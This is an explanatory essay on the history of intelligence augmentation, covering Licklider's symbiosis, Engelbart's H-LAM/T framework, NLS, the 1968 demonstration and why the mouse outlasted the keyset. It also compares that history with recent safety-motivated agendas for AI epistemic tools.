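# Intelligence augmentation and the AI-safety case for better reasoning tools

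## What are intelligence augmentation and safety-motivated epistemic tools?

Intelligence augmentation is the effort to help people understand more and solve harder problems by improving their tools, concepts, methods and training. Researchers usually contrast it with building machines that do the work alone. The idea took shape in the early decades of electronic computing. Around 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that computers, then used mostly to run prepared calculations for large institutions, could work alongside people on hard problems. Their successors often use the term "tools for thought" for media or tools that let people have thoughts that would be impossible or very difficult to have without them.

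Since about 2023, a second group has pursued a similar-sounding aim for a different reason. Its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they think better-informed people and institutions would be more likely to avoid one. They therefore want developers to use AI to build software that helps people judge evidence, foresee consequences and reach agreements.

The older tradition has some sixty years of experience with tools of this kind, much of it with tools that people stopped using. The newer group has only begun to build. One question is which of the older tradition's lessons the newer group has adopted. Some of those lessons may no longer apply, now that AI systems can do much of the thinking that earlier tools could only support.

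### Augmentation and automation

A bank employee deciding on a loan can enter the applicant's income, existing debts and the interest rate into a spreadsheet, then vary the rate to see how the monthly repayment changes. She may find that the applicant can afford the loan at one rate but not at a slightly higher one, and then try a longer term. An automated credit system takes the same figures and returns an approval or a refusal. The arithmetic may be much the same, but the spreadsheet helps the employee understand the case better and leaves the decision to her, while the credit system makes the decision and may leave her with no idea why.

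Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to comprehend it and to derive solutions. Both bank systems yield a solution, but they differ in whether they help the user comprehend the problem. The definition might still cover a machine that gave fast answers and taught its user nothing, because Engelbart counted faster solutions as a gain in their own right. Later in the report, though, Engelbart assumed that the decisive step in solving a complex problem comes from the state of the person's mind, and that the basic purpose of everything the system does beforehand is to bring the mind to that state. The credit system does not meet that condition.

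A system does not augment intelligence just because a person takes part in it. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described large control systems whose operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because they had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". Similarly, a bank employee who sees only the applications that credit software cannot read is doing the work left over from automation, using software that nobody designed to help her think.

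The same language model can write a loan assessment for an employee or ask her difficult questions about her own, so a tool's sophistication doesn't determine whether it augments her reasoning. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, draw the line by the direction in which the user reasons. In process-oriented support, the software helps with difficulties along the way and the user reasons forward to a solution. In end-to-end automation, the AI produces a solution and the user reasons backward from it, which they think raises the risk of over-reliance. On this account, augmentation depends on use as well as design. For example, an employee who pastes figures into a colleague's spreadsheet template and copies out the result is using the spreadsheet as she would use an automated credit system.

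Intelligence augmentation does not require a computer. The designer Maggie Appleton's *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects* counts written language, maps, Hindu-Arabic numerals and the Socratic method as tools for thought, along with the spreadsheet, which bookkeepers used on paper long before it reached a screen. Appleton complains that the phrase's meaning has narrowed. Kenneth Iverson, a computer scientist, first used it for notation, and it now appears on the landing pages of note-taking apps. Engelbart's conception was also broader than the app-makers', since he included language, methods and training alongside physical equipment. This matters when comparing the tradition with newer work, because a lesson from it may concern how people learn to use a tool and have little to do with the software.

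### Software and biology

In current writing about AI risk, "intelligence augmentation" often refers to genetic engineering, selective breeding, brain implants or the emulation of whole brains on computers, all of which would change or replace a person's brain. Software augmentation instead changes the tools a person works with.

Engelbart deliberately kept to the software side. He at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, because he wanted a better match between existing intelligence and the problems it faced. When he later accepted the term, he added that it did not imply any attempt to increase "native human intelligence". Instead, a trained person together with their tools, language and methods would form a whole that exhibited more intelligence. He expected large gains without changing biology because he thought it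 unlikely that intelligence was what limited a person's effectiveness. If that is right, better equipment and methods can make people much more effective with the intelligence they already have.

The boundary was never sharp. Engelbart allowed that some research might involve special drugs. In *As We May Think*, the essay usually treated as the start of this tradition, the engineer Vannevar Bush (1945) suggested, but did not predict, that machines might one day pick up signals directly from the nerves. In 2019, Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, researchers who design tools for thought, reported that people often asked them why they didn't work on brain-computer interfaces or artificial general intelligence instead. They replied that both subjects were important, exciting and better funded, and that they had "wrestled hard" with the question.

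People who fear a catastrophe from AI favor software over biological enhancement largely because of timing. Children with edited genes would need decades to grow up and make decisions, and implants that improve reasoning depend on medical advances that will probably come later than the AI systems in question. A small team can write and release software in months. This argument only requires that the relevant decisions about AI come before biological enhancement could inform them. It leaves open whether such enhancement would work or be a good idea.

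### Epistemics and existential risk

"Epistemics" is jargon for how people and societies find out what is true and decide what to trust. It covers both a voter's habit of checking rumours and a scientific journal's peer review. *AI for epistemics* describes it more simply as "how we make sense of the world and figure out what's true".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on the effects of advanced AI, connects this risk to people's reasoning in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Finnveden argues that hardly anyone with power wants AI to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, it will most likely be through "unforced errors" by people who underestimated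 the danger. Finnveden's personal estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people could be relied on to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This reasoning explains why someone whose main concern is extinction might fund a fact-checking tool.

An epistemic tool is software that aims to improve epistemics. For example, if a reader comes across a striking statistic in an article, a tool for tracing provenance would bring up the study behind the number and some indication of how robust the number is. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) contains nineteen proposals, including software that traces claims or scores a speaker's past accuracy, assistants that warn people before they do something regrettable, forecasting services, negotiation aids, and systems that verify an agreement without exposing the parties' secrets.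 Only some of these are strictly epistemic tools. A negotiation aid, for instance, is meant to help people agree, although its designers hope it will also help them find out what is true.

The proposals share a motive. A safety-motivated agenda is a published programme to get such tools built, mainly because better reasoning should lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. A company that sold an identical fact-checker to newspapers purely to make money would not have a safety-motivated agenda.

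Epistemic tools and augmentation overlap only in part, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. Epistemic tools are judged by whether their users end up with more accurate beliefs, and augmentation by whether people understand more and can solve more. A warning beside an unreliable politician's statements might improve what readers believe without making them any better at judging politicians. Finnveden's standard for a society with excellent epistemics is that "people or AI systems" with informed and unbiased beliefs make the important decisions, which leaves room for a good deal of automation. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), an earlier list of proposals by Finnveden, counts it as a benefit that people could more reliably outsource hard investigations to honest AI systems. In the bank example, such a tool is closer to the credit system than to the spreadsheet. It may still be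 the right thing to build, but lessons about helping people think don't necessarily apply to it, because it does the thinking for them.

### A short chronology

- 1945: Bush published *As We May Think*. It described the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold a person's books and papers on microfilm and let its owner join any two items into a lasting trail.
- 1960: Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which envisaged people setting goals and judging results while computers did the routine work in between.
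- 1962: Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, completed *Augmenting Human Intellect* for the US Air Force.
- 1968: On 9 December Engelbart and his team demonstrated their computer system, NLS, to a conference in San Francisco. The Doug Engelbart Institute, in *Doug's Great Demo*, puts the length of the session at 90 minutes and the audience at about 2,000. The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency had jointly funded the system, according to DARPA's *Mother of All Demos*.
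- 1986: K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology, argued that hypertext and better institutions for settling factual disputes would help society to handle dangerous technologies.
- 2019: Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) published the essay *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, around which, in the account of Appleton, the recent enthusiasm for the phrase began.
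- 2024: Finnveden published *Project ideas* in January and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* in August.
- 2025: The Future of Life Foundation, which helps new organisations to start, ran a twelve-week programme for people who wanted to build tools for reasoning and coordination. The announcement, Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and described the fellowship as potentially "decisive in averting existential risk".
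- 2026: Forethought published its design sketches from February onward.

Drexler's place in this sequence makes it hard to separate the two histories neatly. Concern about catastrophe had reached the older tradition more than thirty years before the current agendas, so there was at least one way for ideas to pass from one group to the other, though this doesn't show that they did.

### Inherited, rediscovered or absent

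Similarity is weak evidence that Engelbart influenced the later work. In 1962 he warned that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output, and that solving them was becoming more urgent. In 2026 Forethought's writers worried that foresight about AI is very limited while events move faster and faster. The two concerns are similar, but anyone who watches a technology change quickly might have the same worry without having read Engelbart.

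Citations give a firmer way to classify each lesson. A lesson counts as inherited if the newer authors cite the older work for it, as rediscovered if they state it without citing that work, and as absent if they do neither. The citation must be for the lesson itself, so citing Engelbart in an introduction doesn't count as inheriting his views on training if the author never discusses training.

Engelbart's debt to Bush is an example of well-documented intellectual influence. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (May 1962), Engelbart asked Bush for permission to quote *As We May Think* at length. He remembered reading the essay in the autumn of 1945, in a Red Cross library on the Philippine island of Leyte, and said it had "probably influenced me quite basically". The programme he enclosed also cites Licklider's 1960 paper.

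The same letter shows a weakness in the test. Engelbart told Bush that he had come across the essay again only about three years earlier, and was startled by how closely his own aims, which he had set in 1951, had followed it. If he had published those aims in, say, 1955, he might well have not mentioned Bush. A later reader applying the test would then have classed the ideas as rediscovered, although they very likely came from Bush. "Rediscovered" can therefore mean only that the authors did not acknowledge an earlier source.

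That mistake is more likely with the newer literature, much of which consists of online essays with informal references. Finnveden's August 2024 essay has a section on previous work that covers AI forecasting, AI persuasion and government after artificial general intelligence. It does not mention Bush, Licklider, Engelbart, Matuschak or Nielsen. But Finnveden calls the list incomplete, and a writer who knows a tradition well may see no reason to cite it in a piece about what to fund next.

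## What did Licklider and Engelbart propose?

In 1960 most scientists who used a computer never touched it. They worked out a problem in advance, submitted it on punched cards, and collected a printout hours or days later. Licklider and Engelbart wanted people to work with a computer from minute to minute, while still unsure what the problem was. They differed over how much people would have to change, and neither could yet show that the idea worked.

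### Licklider's working day

Licklider's field was hearing. According to Rheingold (1985), a history of computing that quotes Licklider's recollections, he tried to build a mathematical model of how the brain perceives pitch, but it grew too complicated to work out by hand. He looked for studies of how researchers spent their time and found none, so he kept a record of his own hours in the spring and summer of 1957.

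Licklider reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the level of speech against noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable. He then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He also spent hours plotting graphs and hours teaching an assistant to plot them.

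Licklider also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. If he was right, a machine that plots a graph in a second saves time and also lets a researcher pursue questions otherwise dismissed as too laborious.

The only evidence for this is Licklider's record of his own time. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and he cut back his plan for detailed records once he found that keeping them had become the main thing he did. He published no breakdown of the hours. The 85 per cent figure also depends on what counts as preparation, because his list of "clerical or mechanical" activities includes working out the logical consequences of a set of assumptions, which many people would call thinking. He hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was.

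### Symbiosis, for the time being

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. In his example, only one kind of insect pollinates the fig tree, and that insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig. He thought people and computers could come to depend on each other similarly because their strengths were different. Computers were fast and accurate, but they could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time, and only as programmed. People, though slow and prone to mistakes, could change course when they learned something new.

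Licklider envisaged a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, judge results and handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer's routine work would include turning hypotheses into models, testing the models against data and plotting the results. Where statistical analysis was possible, it might offer an elementary evaluation of a proposed course of action. It would attempt some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

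Speed mattered as much as the division of tasks. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets 47 seconds of calculation next week. The result is a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic to test in another simulation. By then the battle is over. A scientist was in less of a hurry, but the same delay made trial and error impractical. He had to know exactly what to ask before he started, and Licklider thought finding the question was often the hard part.

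A computer fast enough for this was far too expensive for one person, so many users would have to share it. Licklider pictured that in ten or fifteen years a "thinking center" would combine the functions of a library with the new partnership between people and computers. He also pictured a network of these centers, with high-capacity lines between them and leased wires running to individual users. Most of the obstacles he listed were technical, such as the cost of memory, the gap between human and computer languages, and the lack of any display as convenient as a pencil and pad.

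Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last for ever. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He noted that one program already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar errors. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

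Licklider based his timeline on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He divided the intervening twenty years into five for developing symbiosis and fifteen for using it, though he said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wrote that those years should be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of ...".

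Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years is too wide to be much of a forecast. More importantly, he recommended symbiosis as the best arrangement for a period of unknown length. A machine that could think well on its own would therefore be consistent with his view, and would suggest that the period was ending, as it may be now.

### Engelbart's argument from complexity and urgency

Engelbart began his case for augmentation by warning that society's problems were becoming more complex and more urgent. He attributed the urgency to the rising pace and increasingly global reach of human activity. He also called the ability to solve problems possibly a society's most important resource, since a society needs it to develop and use all the others. He concluded that any promising way to improve that ability deserved serious effort.

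Engelbart compared the growth of complexity with the growth of population and output, but to conclude that society is falling behind, he needed to compare it with the growth of society's ability to solve problems. That ability might also be growing quickly, since a larger and richer population can train more scientists and administrators. He measured neither complexity nor problem-solving ability. It is plausible that extra people don't help much with a problem that somebody has to understand as a whole, but Engelbart didn't show it.

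Engelbart wrote that an enlightened society should pursue augmentation if someone could show it "a reasonable approach and some plausible benefits". He saw no particular reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness should not match the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

### H-LAM/T and the hierarchy of capabilities

Engelbart started from the observation that hardly anybody solves a complex problem with an unaided mind. People think in small steps, and their culture supplies the means to break a large problem into what Engelbart called "little steps". He called these means of augmentation and sorted them into four kinds. In slides about the 1962 report, Nielsen (2015) gives the example of 427 × 784, which is hard for an unaided person and easy with paper and pencil. Doing that multiplication involves all four kinds.

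- **Artifacts** are physical objects, including those for handling symbols. Here they are the paper and pencil.
- **Language** is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols for those concepts. Arabic numerals belong here. Roman numerals can express the same quantities, but they make the multiplication much harder.
- **Methodology** covers procedures and strategies, such as multiplying by one digit at a time and adding up the results.
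- **Training** is the practice that makes someone competent with the other three. A person who has seen long multiplication only once will probably get the answer wrong.

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system he called H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Giving a clerk a computer changes only the artifact. Her concepts, procedures and skills still suit pencil and paper until someone redesigns them too.

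Engelbart pictured a person's abilities as a hierarchy, with each capability built from smaller ones. Writing a memo involves planning it, developing the subject, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these steps can be broken down further, eventually to single pencil strokes. Some of the work happens in the writer's head, some happens inside a machine, and much of it combines the two. An "executive" capability, made up of habit, strategy and rules of thumb, determines what the writer does next. Because many higher capabilities use the same low-level skill, a change near the bottom can affect capabilities much higher up.

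Engelbart used an imagined typewriter to show how a better tool for a simple task can change more complex work. When the writer passed a pencil-like stylus over a line of existing text, the machine would type the line again. This faster copying makes old drafts easy to rearrange, so she can start by writing down her thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. She can also update her notes easily, which lets her keep more elaborate files and use them to take on more complicated projects. Complex work can also change simpler tasks, when a new method gives her a use for some minor skill that previously had none.

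If Engelbart was right about this, a test of copying speed would miss most of the typewriter's value. He concluded that researchers had to experiment on the whole system, because no existing theory could predict how it would perform. The same idea also explains his interest in ordinary text. The *MouseSite Archive*, an online archive of his work, summarises his March 1962 funding proposal, in which he objected to the stereotype of the computer as a mathematical instrument. He argued that mathematical concepts were only a small part of what people symbolised in their work, and that a computer could manipulate the rest too.

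### A pencil tied to a brick

The hierarchy rested on a stronger claim, that tools for handling symbols affect what people think as well as how fast they work. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart proposed a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis" that a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual activity also depend on how individuals manipulate symbols outside their heads. To show this, he considered imagining a better tool than the pencil and working out the consequences, but found it easier to make a worse one.

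Engelbart and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote a passage with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely than with an ordinary pencil. To hurry, they had to write larger, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm.

Engelbart then asked what would have happened if people had never had anything better. Their brains could be just as powerful as ours, but record-keeping would be such hard work that commerce and government would take different forms. Calculations and long written arguments would require so much effort that fewer people would experiment with difficult ideas, and everyone would learn more slowly. Written symbols would probably be different too, because people would prefer ones that needed little movement.

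Roach (2024), in *Writing Bricks*, quotes a later talk in which Engelbart said it was "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do. On this view, the pencil is just one point on a scale, with the brick below it and, Engelbart hoped, the computer far above it.

The experiment measured only handwriting, and everything about thought and civilisation was conjecture. Engelbart himself spoke only of "intuitive substantiation". A very bad tool can obstruct thinking, but it doesn't follow that a very good one improves thinking by a similar amount, since beyond a certain speed writing may no longer be what holds people back. In *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, Nelson (1974) admired the brick as a teaching example but observed that Engelbart could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself. Engelbart's (1963) book chapter condensing the report, *A Conceptual Framework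 for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, kept the hypothesis but left out the brick example.

### The memex and the note cards

Engelbart discussed a design for a better tool that nobody had built, the memex, a microfilm desk imagined by Bush. He reprinted several pages of Bush's essay on it. Bush's example was a scholar who wonders why the short Turkish bow was apparently superior to the English longbow in the Crusades. The scholar finds an encyclopedia article, ties it to a passage in a history book, and branches off into textbooks on elasticity, adding notes along the way. These linked items form a trail, which the scholar can still run through for a friend years later and copy into the friend's memex. Bush expected some people to make a profession of building trails for others.

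Engelbart remarked that a person could do much the same as the memex with relatively ordinary photographic equipment and filing systems, but it would take so long that memory and patience would give out. The memex added speed and convenience, and he thought enough of both could turn a method that nobody would bother with into a normal way of working. His brick example makes the reverse point, that a slower and more awkward tool can make a normal way of working impractical.

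Engelbart had some experience of the slow, manual version. For eight years he had kept his notes on edge-notched cards, one idea or fact to a card, and sorted the deck with a needle to find the relevant ones. Once he tried to plan a memo about a research project this way. The cards soon fell into three groups, covering what the memo should achieve, how to organise it and what it might contain, and each group had subgroups. Copying and rearranging the statements became tedious. When he revised a statement, he could not always remember why he had written it that way. Keeping track of the cards and their relationships left him too little attention for the memo itself.

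He concluded that he needed better equipment, and estimated that a suitable card machine could make a link in about three seconds and follow one in three to five. Another possible conclusion was that a memo isn't worth that much organising, however good the machine, and a single trial by the system's inventor could not show which was right.

### Arguments as linked statements

Engelbart described the computer version through a fictional story. The reader visits a laboratory some years in the future, where a friendly researcher called Joe demonstrates the system on two screens. The most detailed scene is about building an argument.

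Joe explains that books and papers set out statements one after another, but reasoning is rarely a simple sequence. A conclusion may depend on the second and ninth statements but not the eighth. Joe calls this "a conceptual network but not a conceptual chain". His system records the network, so readers don't have to work it out for themselves as they do on paper.

The visitor starts by talking and fills five screens with rambling remarks about what the system can do. With Joe's help, the visitor deletes some, rewords others and groups the rest under headings. Then they add links to help with three questions a reader might have about any statement.

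The first question is "What's this?" The computer can help answer it by diagramming a difficult sentence and bringing up the definition of any term. Joe and the visitor answer "How come?" by picking out the earlier statements on which the current one directly rests and marking them as its antecedents. The computer clears everything else off the screen, and the visitor ranks the antecedents by importance. Repeating this step leads back to the argument's premises, accepted facts and objectives. "So what?" requires no further marking, since the computer can follow the same links in reverse to find the statements that depend on the current one. It can also draw the whole argument as a network of dots and lines. When the visitor points to a dot, the statement it represents appears on the other screen.

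Suppose the bank employee from the earlier example uses such a system to recommend a seven-year loan. Her recommendation is based on the applicant's spare monthly income and the size of the repayments. The spare-income figure is based on a payslip and a list of debts. If she discovers that the list omits a debt, she can follow the reverse links to the spare-income figure and the recommendation. She must reconsider both, but the repayment figure is unaffected. With an ordinary memo, she would have to reread the text to work out which parts the missing debt affects.

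Several people can work on one structure. Someone who disagrees with a statement can attach an objection to it and flag it for the group to resolve. Joe reports that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the system. He says newcomers gained "thrilling" problem-solving abilities after fifteen hours of training. Engelbart made these figures up for the story, so they are evidence only of what he hoped for.

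Engelbart is more candid in the story about the labour involved. Somebody has to make the links, and Joe admits that careful labelling slowed the team down, though he thinks it was worth the time. By the end, the team's computer, nicknamed "the Clerk", has begun to make some of the links itself. Engelbart anticipated one way to reduce the work, but he could say little about how a computer would understand the statements well enough to do this, beyond having the team write in a simpler and more precise language than English.

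### Programmers first, and bootstrapping

Engelbart's definition of complex problems covered the work of diplomats, executives and attorneys, but he proposed to start with computer programmers, partly because this would make the research easier. A programmer can tackle a large, realistic problem alone and without a big library. Programs have an exact form, so a computer can work with them more easily than with English prose. Success is also easier to judge, by asking "Does it actually work?" Programmers were also suitable early customers, because most already worked near a computer and would find the new methods less strange than others would.

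Engelbart centred the plan on his remaining reason. The researchers would be writing programs, so any tool that helped programmers would help them build the next tool. He wanted a group of four to six people whose job was to become more effective at their job. They would start with simple tools for writing and editing text, then build more advanced ones. He expected the gains to compound, because people with better ways of handling symbols could devise concepts and procedures they could not have devised before. He described the group as lifting itself "by the bootstraps", and the strategy became known as bootstrapping. Electronic Design (1969) later showed his team carrying out this plan by using its own tools to improve its system.

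Engelbart was relaxed about measurement. He had previously favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but by 1962 he preferred "a quick and rough scaffolding". He expected that if the tools were any good, the group would be able to tell without sophisticated tests. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he thought the group should then bring in more science.

Builders who depend on their own tool every day discover its faults quickly, and they don't spend months evaluating a feature they are about to replace. But they are unusual users. They are skilled and enthusiastic, they understand how the tool works, and their employer pays them to keep using it. An improvement that is obvious to them may be of little use to an attorney. They may also be poor judges of whether it is an improvement at all, because they have put so much work into it.

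Engelbart partly anticipated this difficulty. His plan included a second group that would study outside users and adapt the laboratory's tools to their work and budgets. He suggested that getting society to accept the new techniques "might in fact be the most critical problem of all by then". That proved perceptive, since people later adopted several of his inventions without the system they belonged to.

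### Reassigning tasks or redesigning the system

The two proposals overlap a lot, but Licklider mainly reassigned tasks between person and machine, while Engelbart also wanted to redesign the person's own concepts, habits and skills. In the case of Licklider's graphs, Licklider would have a computer do the plotting so that the scientist could get to the interesting part sooner and more often. Engelbart would also ask what the scientist should do differently once a graph takes a second. Perhaps people could invent new kinds of diagram, new terms for the patterns in them and new routines for testing an idea, which the scientist would then have to learn.

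Licklider and Engelbart expected different things of users. Licklider thought it might be worth giving computers speech recognition, even at considerable expense, because one could hardly take a military commander or a corporation president away from work to learn to type. Engelbart expected people to learn a new keyboard, new notation and some programming. In his story, critics object that ordinary users shouldn't have to program, and a character named Joe replies that this is like excusing the owner of a home workshop from knowing how to change a drill size.

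Licklider and Engelbart differed in emphasis. Licklider wanted to do much more than delegate chores, and hoped that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought", while Engelbart was happy to let the Clerk do routine work. But Licklider divided the work according to what computers of his time did badly, so his boundary between human and machine work moves whenever computers improve. Engelbart's programme depends less on any particular list of human strengths and much more on people's willingness to retrain, which faster computers don't guarantee.

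### What they could show in 1962

Neither man had a working example of what he described. Licklider wrote that no man-computer symbioses existed yet, the necessary equipment was not available, and nobody had written the programs. Engelbart divided the literature on close cooperation between people and computers into reports of actual work and papers offering "speculations and possibilities" without significant experimental results. He put Licklider's paper and his own report in the second group. A year later, he told readers to treat his framework as tentative and not as "a collection of factual statements".

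In a few early experiments elsewhere, including one by Licklider and a colleague, people solved problems at computer displays. These experiments could show that such equipment was feasible, but not that a trained person with redesigned methods would solve harder problems. Testing that required building a costly system and getting people to use it for a long time, so someone had to fund the work before there was evidence that it would succeed.

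In October 1962, the date on Engelbart's report, Licklider moved to the Pentagon to run a new office for information-processing research. Its budget was far larger than most computer researchers were used to. Rheingold lists the Stanford Research Institute, where Engelbart worked, among the thirteen groups that Licklider supported at the start.

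## Why did Engelbart's inventions spread without his system?

Licklider funded Engelbart but wanted him to experiment over a data link on a shared computer in Santa Monica, and the first year produced little. In *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a history he presented in 1986, Engelbart credited the project's survival to an unexpected offer from Bob Taylor, a psychologist then at NASA. With money from NASA and from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built the oN-Line System, or NLS. Other companies later turned the mouse and several other parts of NLS into ordinary computer features, but NLS itself ended up as a minor office product.

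### What NLS could do

NLS was mainly for writing, rearranging and sharing structured text. *Douglas Carl Engelbart* (Barnes, 1997) describes documents in which every paragraph had an outline label. A user could collapse a document to one-line headings, open a heading with a click, or follow a link to another document. Someone checking an argument for gaps could display only the statements at one level of the outline.

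The group later added electronic mail, multiple windows and a shared-screen mode, in which two people on the telephone saw the same document and either could control it. They also kept a Journal, a permanent store of notes, messages and reports that nobody could alter afterwards. Engelbart intended it to work like a professional journal, except that an article could be one sentence long and a citation could point to an exact passage. The laboratory joined the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet, in 1969. In 1974 the Journal held about 20,000 items and catalogue entries for another 10,000 on paper.

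Users gave commands with both hands, moving the mouse with the right and pressing chords with the left on the keyset, a row of five piano-like keys. To copy a word, a user pressed the chords for C and W and clicked on the word, according to *NLS/Augment*, a chapter from a study of hypertext and graphical interfaces. Engelbart gave the example of a skilled user who notices a one-letter mistake in one part of the screen while writing in another. The user could correct it with three keyset strokes during "a casual flick of the mouse hand", before a colleague could have pointed it out.

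All this needed expensive equipment. Large computer monitors would have cost $15,000 to $20,000 each, so the group pointed video cameras at five-inch screens and sent the pictures to television sets. Keeping the display generators running took the full-time work of one and a half people.

### The 1968 demonstration

Visitors to the laboratory took less interest than Engelbart had expected, so he applied to give the December 1968 demonstration in San Francisco. He sat on stage beside a twenty-foot projection of his screen, typed a shopping list and sorted it into categories. The projection showed his hands on the mouse and keyset alongside the result. Two colleagues joined by video from SRI, about 30 miles away. One explained the software, and the other's face appeared in a corner of the screen while he and Engelbart passed control back and forth.

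About seventeen people put the session together, using two leased microwave links. Barnes writes that the session took most of Engelbart's grant. Engelbart recalled only that he was spending research money and that his sponsors preferred not to know the details. The audience may have been smaller than 2,000. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* page on the mouse says only "over a thousand", and Scientific American's *The Origin of the Computer Mouse* says about 1,000.

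The team demonstrated NLS as it normally worked, with no features made for the occasion, but the users were practised and followed a prepared agenda. Nobody gave the team a hard problem and compared its answer with that of a team using paper. Like the display experiments of the early 1960s, the demonstration showed mainly that the equipment worked.

Charles Irby, an audience member who had been working on a ground-control system for spaceflight, was convinced enough to talk his way into a job at the laboratory the following week, and he stayed for seven years. Engelbart had been sure that everybody would now start augmenting. "Well, it didn't happen," he recalled, "but we went ahead anyway."

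### Who used NLS for daily work

The heaviest users of NLS were the people who built it, as Engelbart's bootstrapping plan required. They used it for their software and reports, and eventually for cost records and purchase requests.

NLS also had serious users at other sites, who reached it through the ARPANET. Engelbart's laboratory ran that network's information centre. One of these users was Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet's basic protocols. In recollections gathered by the Doug Engelbart Institute, Cerf says he "made heavy use" of NLS to write and share documents, including the first complete draft of TCP, in December 1974. His experience is better evidence of the system's value than the demonstration, because he was not being paid to promote it and had difficult work to do. But he and his colleagues were also expert programmers, much like the people Engelbart had chosen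 to start with.

Engelbart then opened a service for Defense Department offices, with trainers and customer representatives. The Institute reports users in the United States, Germany and Australia during the 1970s and 1980s. The laboratory developed a box that let distant customers plug a mouse and keyset into an ordinary terminal. On principle, its own staff switched to the same remote service, giving up the fast response of their local displays and, for a time, their built-in graphics. Customers therefore had to learn the same commands as Engelbart's staff, but got less of the speed that made the commands worth learning.

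### From laboratory to office product

Bill English, the engineer who built the first mouse, joined Xerox in 1971, according to Silicon UK. Irby and at least three other colleagues also moved to Xerox PARC, the company's new research centre in Palo Alto, during the 1970s. Barnes attributes several of the departures to the strain of bootstrapping. NLS changed every six to eight months, and the people who had to keep rebuilding it were also the experimental subjects, so they had to learn new roles and methods each time. Psychologists who joined the project as observers noticed that people who had resisted learning a system were later just as unwilling to give it up.

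The departures did not shrink the laboratory immediately. By Engelbart's count it grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, although Barnes puts the peak at about 35. But its purpose changed from 1974, as sponsors paid increasingly for applications and for goals that other organisations had set. Engelbart wrote that the research he cared about "virtually stopped".

Engelbart's laboratory also fit poorly at SRI. Most SRI laboratories were loose groups of researchers who took on small projects as they came, whereas his was developing one ever-larger system and running a service for outside clients. In 1977 SRI invited bids for the business and transferred it to Tymshare, a company that sold time on large computers. Barnes dates the transfer to 1978, but according to a biographical note printed with Engelbart's history, he was working at Tymshare from January 1977. Tymshare renamed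 the system AUGMENT and sold it for office work. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984, and in 1986 Engelbart described "the small AUGMENT business" as one division of a much larger group.

Engelbart's mouse spread widely, and by 2008 Logitech alone had sold a billion mice. But late in life, according to Karabeg's lecture slides *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution*, Engelbart felt that people had understood and implemented only 3.6 per cent of his vision. Some accounts give the figure as 2.8 per cent, but the difference hardly matters because nobody could measure this to a decimal place.

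### The mouse and the keyset

The keyset is a useful comparison because it started out in almost the same way as the mouse. Engelbart's group designed the two to work together, made both standard equipment in the laboratory, and showed both in San Francisco. Both also reached Xerox, where Engelbart (1973) noted that English was working on more advanced versions of each. PARC built versions of NLS for the Alto, its early personal computer, and *Designing Interactions*, a book by the designer Bill Moggridge, recalls the businesslike "clattering of keystrokes" when people demonstrated them. The mouse spread from PARC to Apple and then to nearly every desk, but the keyset did not.

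SRI's management and the loss of research money can't explain why the mouse spread but the keyset didn't, because they affected both devices. The obvious remaining explanation is that the keyset was too hard to learn.

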